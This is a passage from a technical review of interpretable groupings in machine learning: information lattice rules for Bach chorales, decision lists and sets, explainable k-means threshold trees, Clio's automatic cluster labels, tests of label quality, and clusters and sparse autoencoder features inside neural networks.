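The chord C–F–C becomes 0, 5, 0, and the sorted differences are −5 and 5. The chord D–G–D has the same differences, so it belongs to the same cell. But G–C–G, which is the same chord moved to a different pitch, becomes 7, 0, 7. Its differences are −7 and 7, so it falls in a different cell.

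Each step here is elementary, but a musician would find no musical reason for the result, which arises because the numbering starts again at each C. Taking the differences before the remainders would put all three chords in the same cell. So a person can know exactly how to compute a cell without knowing what its members have in common, or whether they share anything that matters.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with combinations, warning that "multiple, alternating joins and meets may hinder comprehension". They consider a single join or meet simple because it amounts to an intersection or a union of concepts. This is right for joins, but a reader has to follow a chain of overlaps to find a cell of a meet.

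We could group all possible two-note chords by their soprano or by their bass. Both groupings make sense, but their meet puts every chord in one cell, because any two chords are linked by a third with the soprano of one and the bass of the other. The advice to stop adding joins and meets early is sensible, but it implies that a partition in the full lattice can be unreadable.

### Low entropy and ease of understanding

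Yu and colleagues prefer low-entropy rules because they are more deterministic, easier to remember and closer to what people ordinarily mean by a rule. Yu and Varshney also call such rules "easy to interpret". But low entropy can't be the only criterion, because the rule on the coarsest partition has zero entropy and is uninformative.

The entropy of an informative rule doesn't fully measure how easy the rule is to understand. On the biased die, the rule that separates {1,4} from the other four faces has an entropy of 0.72 bits, compared with 0.97 for odd/even. It looks arbitrary until someone points out that 1 and 4 are the square numbers. That makes the rule much easier to understand but doesn't change its entropy, which depends only on the probabilities of the cells.

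Some high-entropy rules are very easy to understand. Twelve-tone composers try to use all twelve pitch classes about equally often. If they succeed, the rule "every pitch class is equally common" has the highest entropy possible for twelve cells, about 3.58 bits. The search could also leave this rule out, even though a musician would mention it first. It begins from a uniform distribution, which already satisfies the rule if the range covers whole octaves, so it would have no reason to pick the rule at the start.

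Yu and colleagues accept that some data may be irreducibly complex, in which case the method should find no simple rule that helps explain them. They also doubt that music theory fully governs music. Interpretability by design therefore can't guarantee an explanation, even for a reader who understands every tag.

### Readable for whom

Yu and colleagues want their rules to be interpretable to people with expertise in the subject, not to everyone. They compare the rules to Feynman diagrams, which physicists use to represent interactions between particles and which very few people besides Feynman understood at first. The comparison is fair, but it weakens the claim that the rules are interpretable "by design", because physicists can read the diagrams partly because they have spent years learning physics.

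Yu and colleagues define interpretability as "causability", the extent to which an explanation gives a human expert causal understanding. They also want to avoid two faults that Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas distinguished in 2018. A model is inscrutable if people cannot understand it by inspecting it, and non-intuitive if it relies on statistical relationships that make no sense to them. The chemical rule about argon, potassium and calcium is not inscrutable, because its arithmetic is easy to check, but it is non-intuitive because the grouping makes no chemical sense.

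### The student test

The main evidence from readers comes from a two-week assignment for 23 undergraduates in a programme that combines computer science and music. Yu and colleagues assumed the students all had entry-level knowledge of computing, mathematics and music theory. None had read the system's rules before.

The students first read instructions that defined eight terms, such as "feature" and "histogram". Yu and colleagues expected this reading to take about an hour. The students then worked on 25 rules, each presented as a histogram with its tag. Eleven rules described single chords, and fourteen gave the probabilities of a chord's type based on the chord before it. Yu and colleagues left symmetries out of the tags because the students had not studied group theory.

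For each rule, the students wrote whether it agreed or disagreed with any music theory they knew, and whether it suggested something new. They would get no credit for restating the histogram, such as by reporting a 91.2% chance of "0, 0, 4, 7", but would get credit for identifying a C major triad.

Yu and colleagues graded the answers against a list of musical keywords, with two points for each rule. After the deadline, they went through the list with the students, who could object to keywords or argue for new ones. They added the keywords that the group accepted and then graded the answers by hand.

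| Score out of 50 | Students |
|---|---|
| 50 | 3 |
| 40–49 | 7 |
| 30–39 | 2 |
| 20–29 | 4 |
| 10–19 | 1 |
| Below 10 | 1 |
| Did not do the assignment | 5 |

Of the 18 students who did the assignment, 12 scored at least 30. Yu and colleagues conclude that most of them could interpret most of the rules, and the scores support this. After about an hour of reading, students with the right background could often translate a tag and a histogram into musical terms. We don't know why the other five students didn't do the assignment, though they may have found it too hard or just been busy. Including them lowers the share who scored at least 30 from 67% to 52%.

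Settling the keywords by discussion after the deadline allowed for rules with more than one correct reading. But the students had an incentive to argue for the words they had already written, so the discussion was more likely to raise scores than to lower them.

The choice of rules matters more. Yu and colleagues made sure that every histogram contained at least one standard musical idea, so a student could do well by recognizing familiar material. The test therefore provides little evidence about how people would cope with unfamiliar rules, which matter most for discovering new knowledge. It also provides no evidence about symmetry tags.

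There was no comparison group, so we can't tell how much the partitions helped. Another class might have learned just as much from a list of Bach's most common chords. The students also did not have to use the rules, for example by choosing which of two chords was more likely to come next in a chorale.

Yu and colleagues also report a score of 0.82 on the System Causability Scale. The scale has ten statements, such as "I found the explanations helped me to understand causality", each rated from 1 to 5. The score is the total divided by 50. Yu and colleagues, not the students, worked out the ratings. For four of the statements, they used the average mark, converted to 4 out of 5.

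They did not use the marks for the other six ratings. For example, they gave "I did not need support to understand the explanations" the full 5 because the students had worked independently, but the assignment had asked them to. The score of 0.82 is mostly the developers' own assessment of their system, since it would still have been 0.58 if the four ratings based on the marks had all been 1.

### If-then rules and the problem of overlap

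Most research on readable rules concerns if-then rules, which predict a label for each case. One common form is the decision list, which *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) defines as a sequence of rules in which the first rule that applies decides the answer. The last rule has no condition, so every case gets an answer. Here is a small example:

1. If it gives milk, it is a mammal.
2. If it has wings, it is a bird.
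3. Otherwise, it is neither.

A bat gives milk and has wings. The list correctly classifies it as a mammal because the rule about milk comes first, but the rule about wings, read alone, would classify it as a bird. The full rule is "if it has wings and does not give milk, it is a bird". In a longer list, the tenth rule would have nine unstated exceptions. *Truly Unordered Probabilistic Rule Sets for Multi-class Classification* (2022) points out that readers of a list have to understand how the rules relate to one another as well as what each one means.

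A decision set has no order, so the rules about milk and wings both apply to the bat and give different answers, and the system needs some way to choose. According to *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* (2024), existing methods resolve such overlaps only after learning the rules, for example by ranking them or averaging their probabilities. Ranking brings back a hidden order, but sets may still be easier to use than lists. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) cites a 2016 study by Lakkaraju and colleagues in which people described a model's decision boundaries faster and more accurately from decision sets than from lists.

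Conflicts of this kind are common in practice. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) reports how often two rules with different predictions could apply to the same case. This was true of about 50% of such pairs in decision sets from Orange, a data-mining program, and of 99% in Boomer, a program that combines many rules to improve accuracy. Boomer relies on overlap by design, so its result is not surprising, but a reader can learn very little about the final prediction from one of its rules.

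Siala and colleagues also prove that if a rule applies to a case and never overlaps a rule with a different prediction, its conditions guarantee the prediction, whatever the other features are. A reader can then see the reason directly from the rule. Without this property, the reader has to check the other rules too. For decision lists, earlier work proved that finding a minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction is computationally hard.

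A partition prevents overlap because every case is in exactly one cell. In a decision tree, the cells are the leaves, and each case follows one path to one leaf. But the descriptions of the cells can be longer than necessary. If a tree tests for wings before milk, it needs one leaf for winged animals that give milk and another for wingless animals that give milk. Both leaves are labeled "mammal", so the condition about wings is unnecessary.

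Siala and colleagues found unnecessary conditions of this kind in 175 of the 196 classification trees they built with the software library scikit-learn. Another 21 trees exceeded the time limit. On average, about a third of the conditions in the 175 trees were unnecessary.

Yang's (2024) Leiden University dissertation, *Information-theoretic Partition-based Models for Interpretable Machine Learning*, presents a method that lets rules overlap only if they give similar probabilities. Suppose one rule gives older patients a 30% chance of returning to intensive care, and another gives diabetic patients a 32% chance. An older diabetic patient meets both conditions, but it hardly matters which rule we use. If the probabilities were 10% and 60%, the method would look for different rules. Yang treats the remaining overlaps as a sign of uncertainty about which rule describes a case best.

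Information lattice learning uses several partitions at once, so cells from different partitions overlap. The rules about odd and small rolls of the die don't conflict, because they don't predict any particular roll, but they allow the probability of a roll that is both odd and small to be anywhere from 30% to 60%. Overlapping probabilistic rules therefore give a range, rather than the two answers that overlapping if-then rules can give. Lifting then picks one number from the range by a calculation the reader doesn't see.

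### Experiments on reading rules

Designers of rule-based systems usually assume that fewer and shorter rules are easier to understand. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025), for example, measures the complexity of a rule set by counting the conditions in all its rules. Experiments with readers partly support this assumption but suggest that length may not be the main difficulty.

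Lage and colleagues asked people to use decision sets about the food preferences or medical treatments of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They recruited 900 people online and kept 367, mainly by excluding those who failed the practice questions. The participants had to predict a recommendation, check one, or decide whether a change in the alien's situation would affect it. Lage and colleagues wrote the decision sets by hand so that they could vary one kind of complexity at a time:

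| Change to the decision set | Effect on the time for a correct answer |
|---|---|
| One more newly defined concept | About 6 seconds longer |
| One more line | About 1 second longer |
| One more term in each output | About 2 seconds longer |
| Input conditions repeated more often | No clear effect |

None of these changes clearly affected accuracy, possibly because participants knew that accuracy was their main goal. More surprisingly, participants took longer when a new concept had its own name and definition than when its conditions stayed inside the longer rules. The difference was about 8 seconds for food and 13 seconds for medicine.

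This is a warning for any method that explains data through new abstractions. "The difference, with octaves ignored" is a concept that newcomers need time to learn. However, each question in the experiment was about a different alien, so participants had little chance to benefit from a concept after learning it. Musicians, by contrast, learn what a pitch class is once and use the idea for years.

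Lage and colleagues also mention psychologist George Miller's work on memory, which explains when new groupings help. The letters CIAFBINSA are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA, but only for people who know those agencies. This fits Yu and colleagues' decision to claim only that experts can read the rules. It also suggests that the rules experts find easiest to read will often be closest to what they already know.

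Rawshan and colleagues tested memory more directly in their mushroom and wine experiment, which compared decision trees with tables of weights showing how much each attribute counts towards the answer. The 340 participants predicted a network's answers, sometimes with the explanation in front of them and sometimes from memory. Another 300 people had failed a screening test that the researchers call straightforward, so the results describe people who could already read the explanations.

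With the tree visible, participants predicted the network's answer correctly 79% of the time for mushrooms and 75% for wine. Without it, they were right 64% of the time for both, compared with 50% for guessing. People who had learned weights did about equally well with and without the explanation. From memory, they beat the tree group on wine by 72% to 64%, but with the explanations visible, the tree group did better on mushrooms, by 79% to 66%. Rawshan and colleagues attribute this partly to the mushroom data being less linear, which suits a tree. Results did not differ significantly between trees with two and three levels of questions.

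The leaves of a tree form a partition, so this study is some of the closest evidence on how well people read rules over a partition. The participants could use the rules while looking at them but remembered them poorly. Rules from information lattice learning may be easier to remember, because a rule like "the soprano is almost always above the bass" doesn't contain a series of numerical thresholds. Nobody appears to have tested this.

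Readers' preferences can also depend on their profession. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) compared four ways of presenting a financial prediction model: a mathematical formula and three simpler rules. With each version, 92% to 100% of answers about the effect of a given condition were correct. People who worked in finance or risk chose a rule that emphasized the direction of each effect in 57% of cases, while AI researchers chose rules based on points in 72%.

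The students who read the rules about Bach were studying both music and computer science, so they were probably better prepared than most musicians or programmers to recognize voice crossing in a histogram tagged "argsort".

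## Naming and describing clusters

A student who looks at a histogram tagged "argsort" and writes "no voice crossing" adds a name that the lattice does not contain. Yu and colleagues consider such names optional, writing in their 2023 paper that "naming equivalence classes is inessential". Their classifier that swaps the labels "men" and "women" still divides people correctly. They are right about the partition as a mathematical object, but people who want to use a partition usually also need its cells named or described.

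The cells {60,72} and {61,73} separate two Cs from two C sharps. Grouping these four notes by pitch class gives the same two cells as grouping them by odd and even numbers. But note 62, a D, would need a new cell if the criterion was pitch class and would join the Cs if it was odd or even, so a list of members isn't enough to determine where a new note belongs. Yu and colleagues avoid this problem by partitioning the whole space of possible data in advance, which gives every note a cell, but clustering algorithms usually work from a sample.

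A name can cause the opposite problem by implying more about a cell than the grouping rule supports. Grouping elements by the remainder when their atomic number is divided by 8 puts lithium, sodium, potassium and bromine in the same cell and rubidium in a different one. A chemist would naturally call the cell containing lithium, sodium and potassium "alkali metals", and would then expect it to include rubidium and exclude bromine.

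It therefore helps to distinguish among a cell's members, the criterion that generated it, and the word people attach to it. Swapping "men" and "women" changes only the words, while replacing "remainder after division by 12" with "unchanged by octave shifts" changes only the criterion. Adding heavier elements to the chemical data changes the members, and the old word may no longer fit.

In the 2018 paper, Yu and colleagues argue that a recognizable mechanism makes a partition understandable. From {men, women}, they write, we recognize that gender is the criterion, and we can then apply it to get {roosters, hens} or {bulls, cows}. But the reader recognizes gender here from the words, and two unnamed lists of people might not suggest it. To apply something we have learned about men to roosters, we also have to know which group of chickens corresponds to the men, and unlabelled partitions do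 not record this. So we can divide things up without names, but names matter much more for recognizing or reusing a division.

### Tags

In information lattice learning, a partition's tag records the feature or symmetry the program used to form the cells, so it can't misdescribe the partition. The tag also lets readers sort new cases. For example, note 62 leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 12, so it is neither a C (remainder 0) nor a C sharp (remainder 1).

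However, a tag describes the whole division, and we also need a way to identify each cell. When a feature defines the division, its value identifies the cell, as "remainder 0" identifies the Cs. A symmetry has no values, so its tag can't be used this way. For example, "unchanged by octave shifts, reordering and transposition" applies to both major and minor triads, so we can identify the major ones only by giving an example, such as C–E–G, or by using the musicians' name for them.

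### Threshold trees

k-means leaves no readable criterion, because the distance to a centre can depend on every feature at once. Dasgupta, Frost and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering*, replace its clusters with those of a small decision tree, which they call a threshold tree. Each branching point compares one feature with a number, and each of the k leaves is a cluster. The path to a leaf serves as the cluster's description and involves at most k − 1 features, however many the data have.

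Suppose a supermarket scores six customers on age and spending, with −1 for below average, 0 for average and 1 for above average. With k set to 2, the best clusters are these:

| Cluster | Customers (age, spending) |
|---|---|
| A | (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) |
| B | (0,−1), (−1,0), (−1,−1) |

The two scores add up to more than zero in cluster A and less than zero in cluster B. A tree with two leaves can't use this sum because it tests only one score. It could divide the customers by whether their age is above average. This rule is easy to explain to a shop manager, but it puts the customer (0,1) with cluster B. The total squared distance from the customers to their cluster centers rises from 2.67 to 4.25, a factor of about 1.6. The other three possible cuts are no better.

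To build larger trees, Dasgupta and colleagues use an algorithm called Iterative Mistake Minimization:

1. Run k-means, or a similar method, to get k centres, and label each point with its nearest centre.
2. List every cut on a single feature that leaves at least one centre on each side.
3. Choose the cut with the fewest mistakes. A mistake is a point that the cut separates from its own centre.
4. Set the mistakes aside, and repeat steps 2 and 3 on each side until every region contains exactly one centre.

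In a two-dimensional example with five clusters, the tree's four cuts make 1, 2, 12 and 0 mistakes, so the tree moves 15 points out of the clusters that k-means gave them. Its descriptions fit its own clusters exactly but fit the k-means clusters only approximately.

Dasgupta and colleagues show that an ordinary decision-tree program can do badly when trained on points labeled with their k-means clusters. Their example has two clusters of 500 points, one on the left and one on the right, and a third cluster of just two points far above them, one over each large cluster. The standard program ID3 first separates left from right, because this cut gives the most information about the labels. This also splits the pair, so in a tree with only three leaves, one of the distant points must share a leaf with a large cluster. The total squared distance from points to their leaf's center then grows without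 limit as the pair moves further away. Choosing the cut with the fewest mistakes avoids this, since a horizontal cut below the pair makes none.

Some decision trees are hard to read even when their clusters are good. In some data sets with k clusters, each cut can split off only one cluster, so the description of the last cluster has k − 1 conditions. *Explaining Kernel Clustering via Decision Trees* (2024) cites a 2023 proof that there is no general way to make such trees shallower.

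### The price of explainability

The price of explainability is the cost of the best tree with k leaves divided by the cost of the best unrestricted clustering, for the worst possible data. For k-means, the cost is the total squared distance from points to their centres. A related method, k-medians, adds up the plain differences on each feature instead. The known bounds have narrowed considerably since 2020:

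| | k-medians | k-means |
|---|---|---|
| Known in 2020 | Between order log k and order k | Between order log k and order k² |
| Known now | At most 1 + S, and about ln k for large k | Between order k and order k ln ln k |

Here "order k" means proportional to k, and S is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(k − 1). The current bounds come from *The Price of Explainability for Clustering* (Gupta, Pittu and colleagues, 2023). For k-medians, the limit is about 3.1 with five clusters and 6.2 with a hundred.

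The k-medians limit comes from a simple method that cuts at random among all the positions that separate at least two centres. The sum S = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(k − 1) arises, for example, when a point is at distance 1 from its own centre and a long distance D from the other k − 1 centres, each in the direction of a different feature. A cut separates the point from a given centre with probability proportional to that centre's distance, so the first cut separates it from its own centre with probability of about 1/((k − 1)D). If the cut removes a far centre instead, the probability at the next cut is about 1/((k − 2)D), and so on up to 1/D. These probabilities add up to S/D. A point that loses its own centre ends up with one at distance D, so the expected distance rises from 1 to about 1 + S.

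Gupta and colleagues prove that this arrangement is the worst case for random cuts, and that for some data no tree can do much better. The gap for k-means remains open. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (Kulkarni, 2026) gives the same range and presents a deterministic method, found by an AI research agent, that achieves the k-medians bound when either the number of clusters or the number of features is fixed.

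The price of explainability can be lower on ordinary data than in the worst case. *Explainable Clustering of Mixture Models* (2024) proves that it is usually close to 1, even with many clusters, if the data come from well-separated sources with few extreme values. Researchers have also lowered it by allowing trees to have more than k leaves or more complicated cuts. According to *SpEx* (2025), one such change lets a tree reproduce any k-means clustering exactly, though the result is arguably less explainable.

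The compactness lost by using a tree doesn't measure how much the tree helps a reader. A tree helps only if its features mean something to the reader, as age and spending do. Programs that cluster texts usually start by turning each text into a list of several hundred numbers, and a threshold on the 212th number would explain nothing.

### Clio: labels written after the fact

For texts, the usual solution is to cluster first and ask a person or a language model to describe the result. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system of this kind that Anthropic built to learn how people use its assistant Claude without having staff read the conversations. It works as follows:

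1. A small language model answers a fixed question about each conversation, such as what the user asked for, in at most two sentences and without personal details.
2. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. k-means groups the lists, often into thousands of clusters.
4. A larger language model reads 50 random summaries from a cluster, along with the 50 closest summaries from outside it. It then writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words, which should fit the members but not the outsiders.
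5. The system merges clusters upwards. It collects them into neighbourhoods of about 40, and the larger model proposes broader names for each neighbourhood and removes duplicates. The model then assigns every cluster to the broader name that suits it best, and renames each new group according to what it received.
6. The system repeats step 5 until it reaches the desired number of top-level groups.

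Separate steps protect privacy by removing clusters that come from too few users or whose descriptions contain private information. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations costs about $49, which helps explain why automatic labels are appealing.

In the bottom layer, k-means forms the clusters and the model then names each one. In the higher layers, the model proposes names first and then assigns clusters to them, so the wording of the names helps determine which clusters are grouped together.

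Two examples from a public collection of conversations show how cluster names become less informative as the clusters get larger. One user asked how to reduce the graphics processor memory needed to train a language model, and another asked for concepts that are "epistemologically real but not metaphysically real". At the bottom level, the system put these requests in sensibly named clusters about language model development and deep philosophical questions, respectively. At the top level, both belong to "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields", a name that would fit almost any request to an assistant.

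Anthropic staff checked each stage by hand, using both random conversations and ones that its safety systems had flagged:

| What reviewers judged | Random | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The summary is accurate | 93% | 98% |
| The name fits the bottom-level cluster | 99% | 96% |
| The name fits the merged group | 95% | 99% |

The reviewers examined 200 summaries and 183 bottom-level clusters. On average, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. For instance, a request to analyze a stock might end up under "analyze business case studies".

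Tamkin and colleagues also tested the whole system on 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages, which Claude wrote to fit 20 known topics. Clio matched 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for guessing. It matched 84% on a similar set about harmful subjects. These results support the summaries and clustering, but provide little evidence about naming at the higher levels, because the test supplied the 20 topic names. When Clio generated its own top-level names, it filed many questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues".

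Cluster names can also mislead however well they are worded. Tamkin and colleagues describe conversation types as "fundamentally a continuous manifold", without well-separated clusters. The k-means algorithm still draws boundaries through this continuum, and giving each side a distinct name suggests a division that the data do not contain.

### Does the group have anything to name?

A label can fail because the group has no common theme. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced a test for this that needs no label. The paper studied topic models, which find sets of words that tend to occur in the same documents. A topic gives every word a probability, and a document can mix several topics, so topics don't partition the words or the documents. But researchers had been interpreting topics as themes, much as people interpret clusters.

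In the word intrusion test, people try to find an intruder among the five most probable words of a topic. The intruder is a word that is improbable in that topic but common in another. Most people easily pick out "apple" from dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow. If the topic has no theme, they can only guess. In the topic intrusion test, people see a document's title and opening sentences with four topics, and try to find the one the model did not assign to the document.

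Chang and colleagues ran these tests with online workers on three kinds of topic model, using articles from the *New York Times* and Wikipedia. The correlated topic model generally predicted the words of new documents best, but its topics did worst in the word intrusion test. This may be partly because its topics overlap in meaning, which would make an intruder from a neighbouring topic hard to spot. Even so, the result was an early warning against using predictive fit to judge whether people can understand a model's groups.

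### Does the label pick out the members?

Even when a group has a clear theme, its label can be too broad or too narrow. Among the dog, the bat, the eagle and the penguin, the cell {bat, eagle} contains the animals that fly. The label "animal" is too broad for this cell because it also applies to the dog and the penguin. "Bird of prey" excludes those two, but it is too narrow because it also excludes the bat. "Flying animal" applies to the bat and the eagle only.

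A reviewer who compares a cluster's label only with its members will accept "animal" as readily as "flying animal" for a cluster of flying animals. Reviewers judged Clio's cluster names in roughly this way, so a score of 99% does not show that the names exclude non-members. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that labels may be too broad or overemphasize some of a cluster's topics, and that several clusters may describe the same behaviour.

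A stricter test is to assign new items to clusters using only the labels, without seeing the clusters' members. *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025) reports such a test in an appendix. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a title, a description, and criteria for inclusion and exclusion for each of 64 clusters of texts. As in Clio, it saw examples from inside the cluster and from neighbouring ones. A language model then read texts that had not been used to write the labels and chose the right cluster from the full list 56% of the time, compared with 1.6% expected by chance. Some of the errors may not be due to poor labels, since a text near a boundary can fit two clusters equally well.

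Murray, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents*, ran an easier test with human judges. They grouped papers from four fields into clusters and gave each cluster two labels. One was a string of its 12 most distinctive terms, and the other was a short phrase by an OpenAI model. The judges saw the titles of three prominent papers and the names of the most common journals, and chose the cluster's label from four options. For 50 clusters in each field, they chose correctly this often:

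| Field | Distinctive terms | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Plant biology | 70% | 78% |
| Oncology | 90% | 82% |
| Artificial intelligence | 92% | 90% |
| Applied and developmental psychology | 94% | 82% |

The average error rate was 17% for the language model's labels and 13.5% for the strings of terms. The strings had an advantage because the judges could match a word such as "abscisic" to the same word in the titles without understanding the topic. The judges reported that the language model's labels were quicker to use, though nobody measured the time.

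The test was lenient in other respects. The three wrong options came from random clusters in the same field, so a vague label could still be the best of the four. The judges were also among the paper's authors, and they saw the same titles and journals the language model had used. When two of them judged the same 50 plant biology clusters, they chose the same label for only 38.

Murray and colleagues found that more of the language model's labels were too vague when it was given only the titles of the most-cited papers, often because those papers were not typical of their cluster. In one oncology cluster, those titles contained none of the cardiology terms common in the rest of the cluster. A label can also cover only part of a cluster. The most distinctive terms of one astrophysics cluster were "lens", "microlensing" and "gravitational lens", followed by terms about the rotation and shape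 of galaxies. An older model labelled it "Galactic Dynamics", which leaves out lensing.

Because the model labels one cluster at a time, it can also give two clusters the same name. Murray and colleagues therefore compare all the labels in a set. They reject duplicates and any label whose embedding is closer to another cluster than to its own, then ask the model to try again, up to ten times. This check is sensible because whether a label is specific enough depends on what the other clusters contain.

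### Do people agree on what the label means?

Two people can accept the same label and still apply it differently. *ProxAnn* (Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé et al., 2025) presents a test built around this possibility. Each participant reads seven documents and 15 keywords from a group and writes a label for it. They then rate how well seven more documents fit that label, from 1 to 5, and rank those documents by how representative they are.

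Hoyle and colleagues applied the test to two topic models and a clustering method, with eight groups from each. They measured agreement between participants with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. These are the results for the ratings of fit:

| Source of the groups | Wikipedia articles | Summaries of US bills |
|---|---|---|
| MALLET (a classical topic model) | 0.71 | 0.31 |
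| CTM (a neural topic model) | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| BERTopic (clustering of embeddings) | 0.57 | 0.32 |

For comparison, groups based on Wikipedia's own categories scored 0.80, so participants could do the task well when the groups were clear. On the Wikipedia articles, people agreed most on the groups from the oldest method.

Agreement was much weaker for the bills, perhaps partly because labels for the same group could differ in scope. One group, with keywords including "consumer", "credit", "employee" and "card", received labels including "Labor and Employment Legislation" and "Individual Protection Laws". Hoyle and colleagues regard the labels for each group as consistent, and these two have something in common. But a bill about credit card fees would fit only "Individual Protection Laws", so a researcher who counted bills by topic could get different totals depending on who named the group.

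Language models can also take this test in place of people, which makes it practical to repeat for every new clustering. Hoyle and colleagues found the best models statistically indistinguishable from a human participant. For the bills, matching one participant is a modest standard, because the participants often disagreed with one another.

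## Clusters inside neural networks

Clio uses a neural network to turn texts into lists of numbers, then clusters the lists to learn about the texts. Researchers also cluster such lists to learn about the network. If a network responds similarly to several inputs, it may be treating them as the same in some respect, and that respect may be a concept the network has learned.

For each input, every layer of a neural network computes a list of numbers, called activations, from the output of earlier layers. Each position in the list is a neuron. In a language model, every token (a word or piece of a word) has its own activations at every layer. We can treat each list as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, so k-means and similar methods apply directly. Grouping the points also groups the inputs that produced them.

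### Image segments and words

Earlier methods could test whether a network used a concept, such as stripes, only if a person supplied examples of it. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, introduced a method called ACE that finds the examples itself. They applied it to Inception-V3, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes:

1. Take 50 images of one class, such as police vans. Cut each image into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to catch textures, parts and whole objects.
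2. Resize each segment, feed it to the network, and record the activations of one late layer.
3. Group the segments with k-means, with k set to 25.
4. Keep only the 40 segments nearest each centre. Drop clusters that are very small or come from only a few images.
5. Score each remaining cluster's importance. To do this, move the activations of images in the class slightly towards the cluster, and count how often the network's score for the class rises.

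For basketball photographs, the most important cluster was the players' jerseys, which ranked above the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues checked 50 training images and found a jersey in 48 of them.

They also tested the clusters on 30 people. In an odd-one-out test like the one for topic models, participants found the intruding image 99% of the time for ACE's clusters and 97% for concepts that people had labelled by hand. Participants agreed less when they had to describe a cluster in one word, with an average of 56% giving the most common word or a synonym. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". So people could see that the segments belonged together without agreeing on what they were. Participants saw only the segments that survived step 4, so these scores don't apply to the original k-means partition.

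In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) applied a similar method to words in BERT, an early language model. They used agglomerative clustering to sort the final layer's activations for about 210,000 word occurrences from news sentences into 1,000 clusters. Three annotators examined 279 of the clusters in context and judged 243 (87%) meaningful. One cluster contained decimal numbers used as percentages, and its neighbour in the clustering tree contained decimal numbers used for money. Another grouped "housekeeper", "maid" and "nanny" with "mothers" and "aunt", even when nothing in the sentence indicated the person's sex.

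"Meaningful" was a lenient standard, since a shared suffix or capital letter was enough. But the clusters did not simply reproduce grammar. Only 30% of the 1,000 matched a part of speech, and no other standard linguistic category that Dalvi and colleagues tried did better.

Many clusters needed several labels. One example is a group of German footballers' first names, all at the beginning of a sentence, which needs labels for nationality, sport, first names and position in the sentence. The same name in the middle of a sentence could fall in a different cluster, and then no single cluster would contain all the German names or all the words that begin sentences.

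### One formula for clusters and features

Let A be a table of activations with one row per item and one column per neuron. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, write the usual methods of finding concepts as one approximation:

A ≈ ZD.

Each row of the dictionary D represents one candidate concept with a list of numbers the same length as an activation. The codes in Z give the amount of each dictionary row in each item. The methods differ in the constraints they place on Z and D. In k-means, the dictionary rows are the cluster centres, and each item has one code equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. A sparse autoencoder allows a few codes per item to be nonzero, with varying strengths. In principal component analysis, all the codes are generally nonzero. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept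 Importance Estimation* (2023) therefore describes k-means codes as extremely sparse and those of principal component analysis as dense.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and responds to four words as shown in the table below. For k-means with two clusters, the best centres are (3,1) and (0,1). The sparse code uses the dictionary rows (3,0), for animals, and (0,2), for plurals.

| Word | Activation | k-means approximation | Sparse approximation |
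|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (3,0) | (3,1) | (3,0) |
| cats | (3,2) | (3,1) | (3,0) + (0,2) |
| plum | (0,0) | (0,1) | no active codes |
| plums | (0,2) | (0,1) | (0,2) |

Both dictionaries have two rows, but the sparse code is exact, while k-means loses the difference between singular and plural and has a total squared error of 4. K-means would also be exact with four clusters, but each word would then have its own cluster, and the codes would not show that "cats" and "plums" are both plural.

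Those four cells are the join of two partitions, animal/fruit and singular/plural. Twenty independent yes-or-no properties have a join of 2^20 cells, or about a million, whereas a sparse code needs only twenty dictionary rows. Researchers moved from disjoint clusters to overlapping features mainly because a token in real text has many properties at once, such as its language, its grammatical role and the topic of the passage.

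### Sparse autoencoders

We might hope to read the properties directly from the neurons, but a single neuron in a language model usually responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small second network that learns a dictionary from the first network's activations. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give this common form, where x is an activation:

z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)), x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

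The calculation has three steps:

1. The encoder, W_enc, computes one number for each feature. There are usually far more features than neurons.
2. TopK keeps the K largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. ReLU then sets any negative ones to zero. The result, z, is the code.
3. The decoder, W_dec, multiplies each active feature's dictionary entry by its number and adds up the results to get the reconstruction, x̂.

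The b terms are constants that the SAE also learns. Training adjusts all these quantities to make the squared distance between x and x̂ small.

Each feature divides the tokens into two cells, those that activate it and those that don't. An SAE therefore resembles the several partitions of information lattice learning more than a single clustering. The join of all these two-cell partitions groups tokens with exactly the same active features. The partitions leave out how strongly each feature activates. Features also have no tags, so a person or a language model has to look at the texts that activate a feature most to find out what it represents. This raises the same problems as naming clusters.

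Large SAEs also have too many features for anyone to read. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, took 36,864 features from one layer of a small model, had a language model describe each one, and arranged the descriptions in a hierarchy of groups. One group concerned punctuation and contained a rare feature for dashes and list markers. This clusters the overlapping features again, but the clusters depend on the wording of the descriptions as well as on the network.

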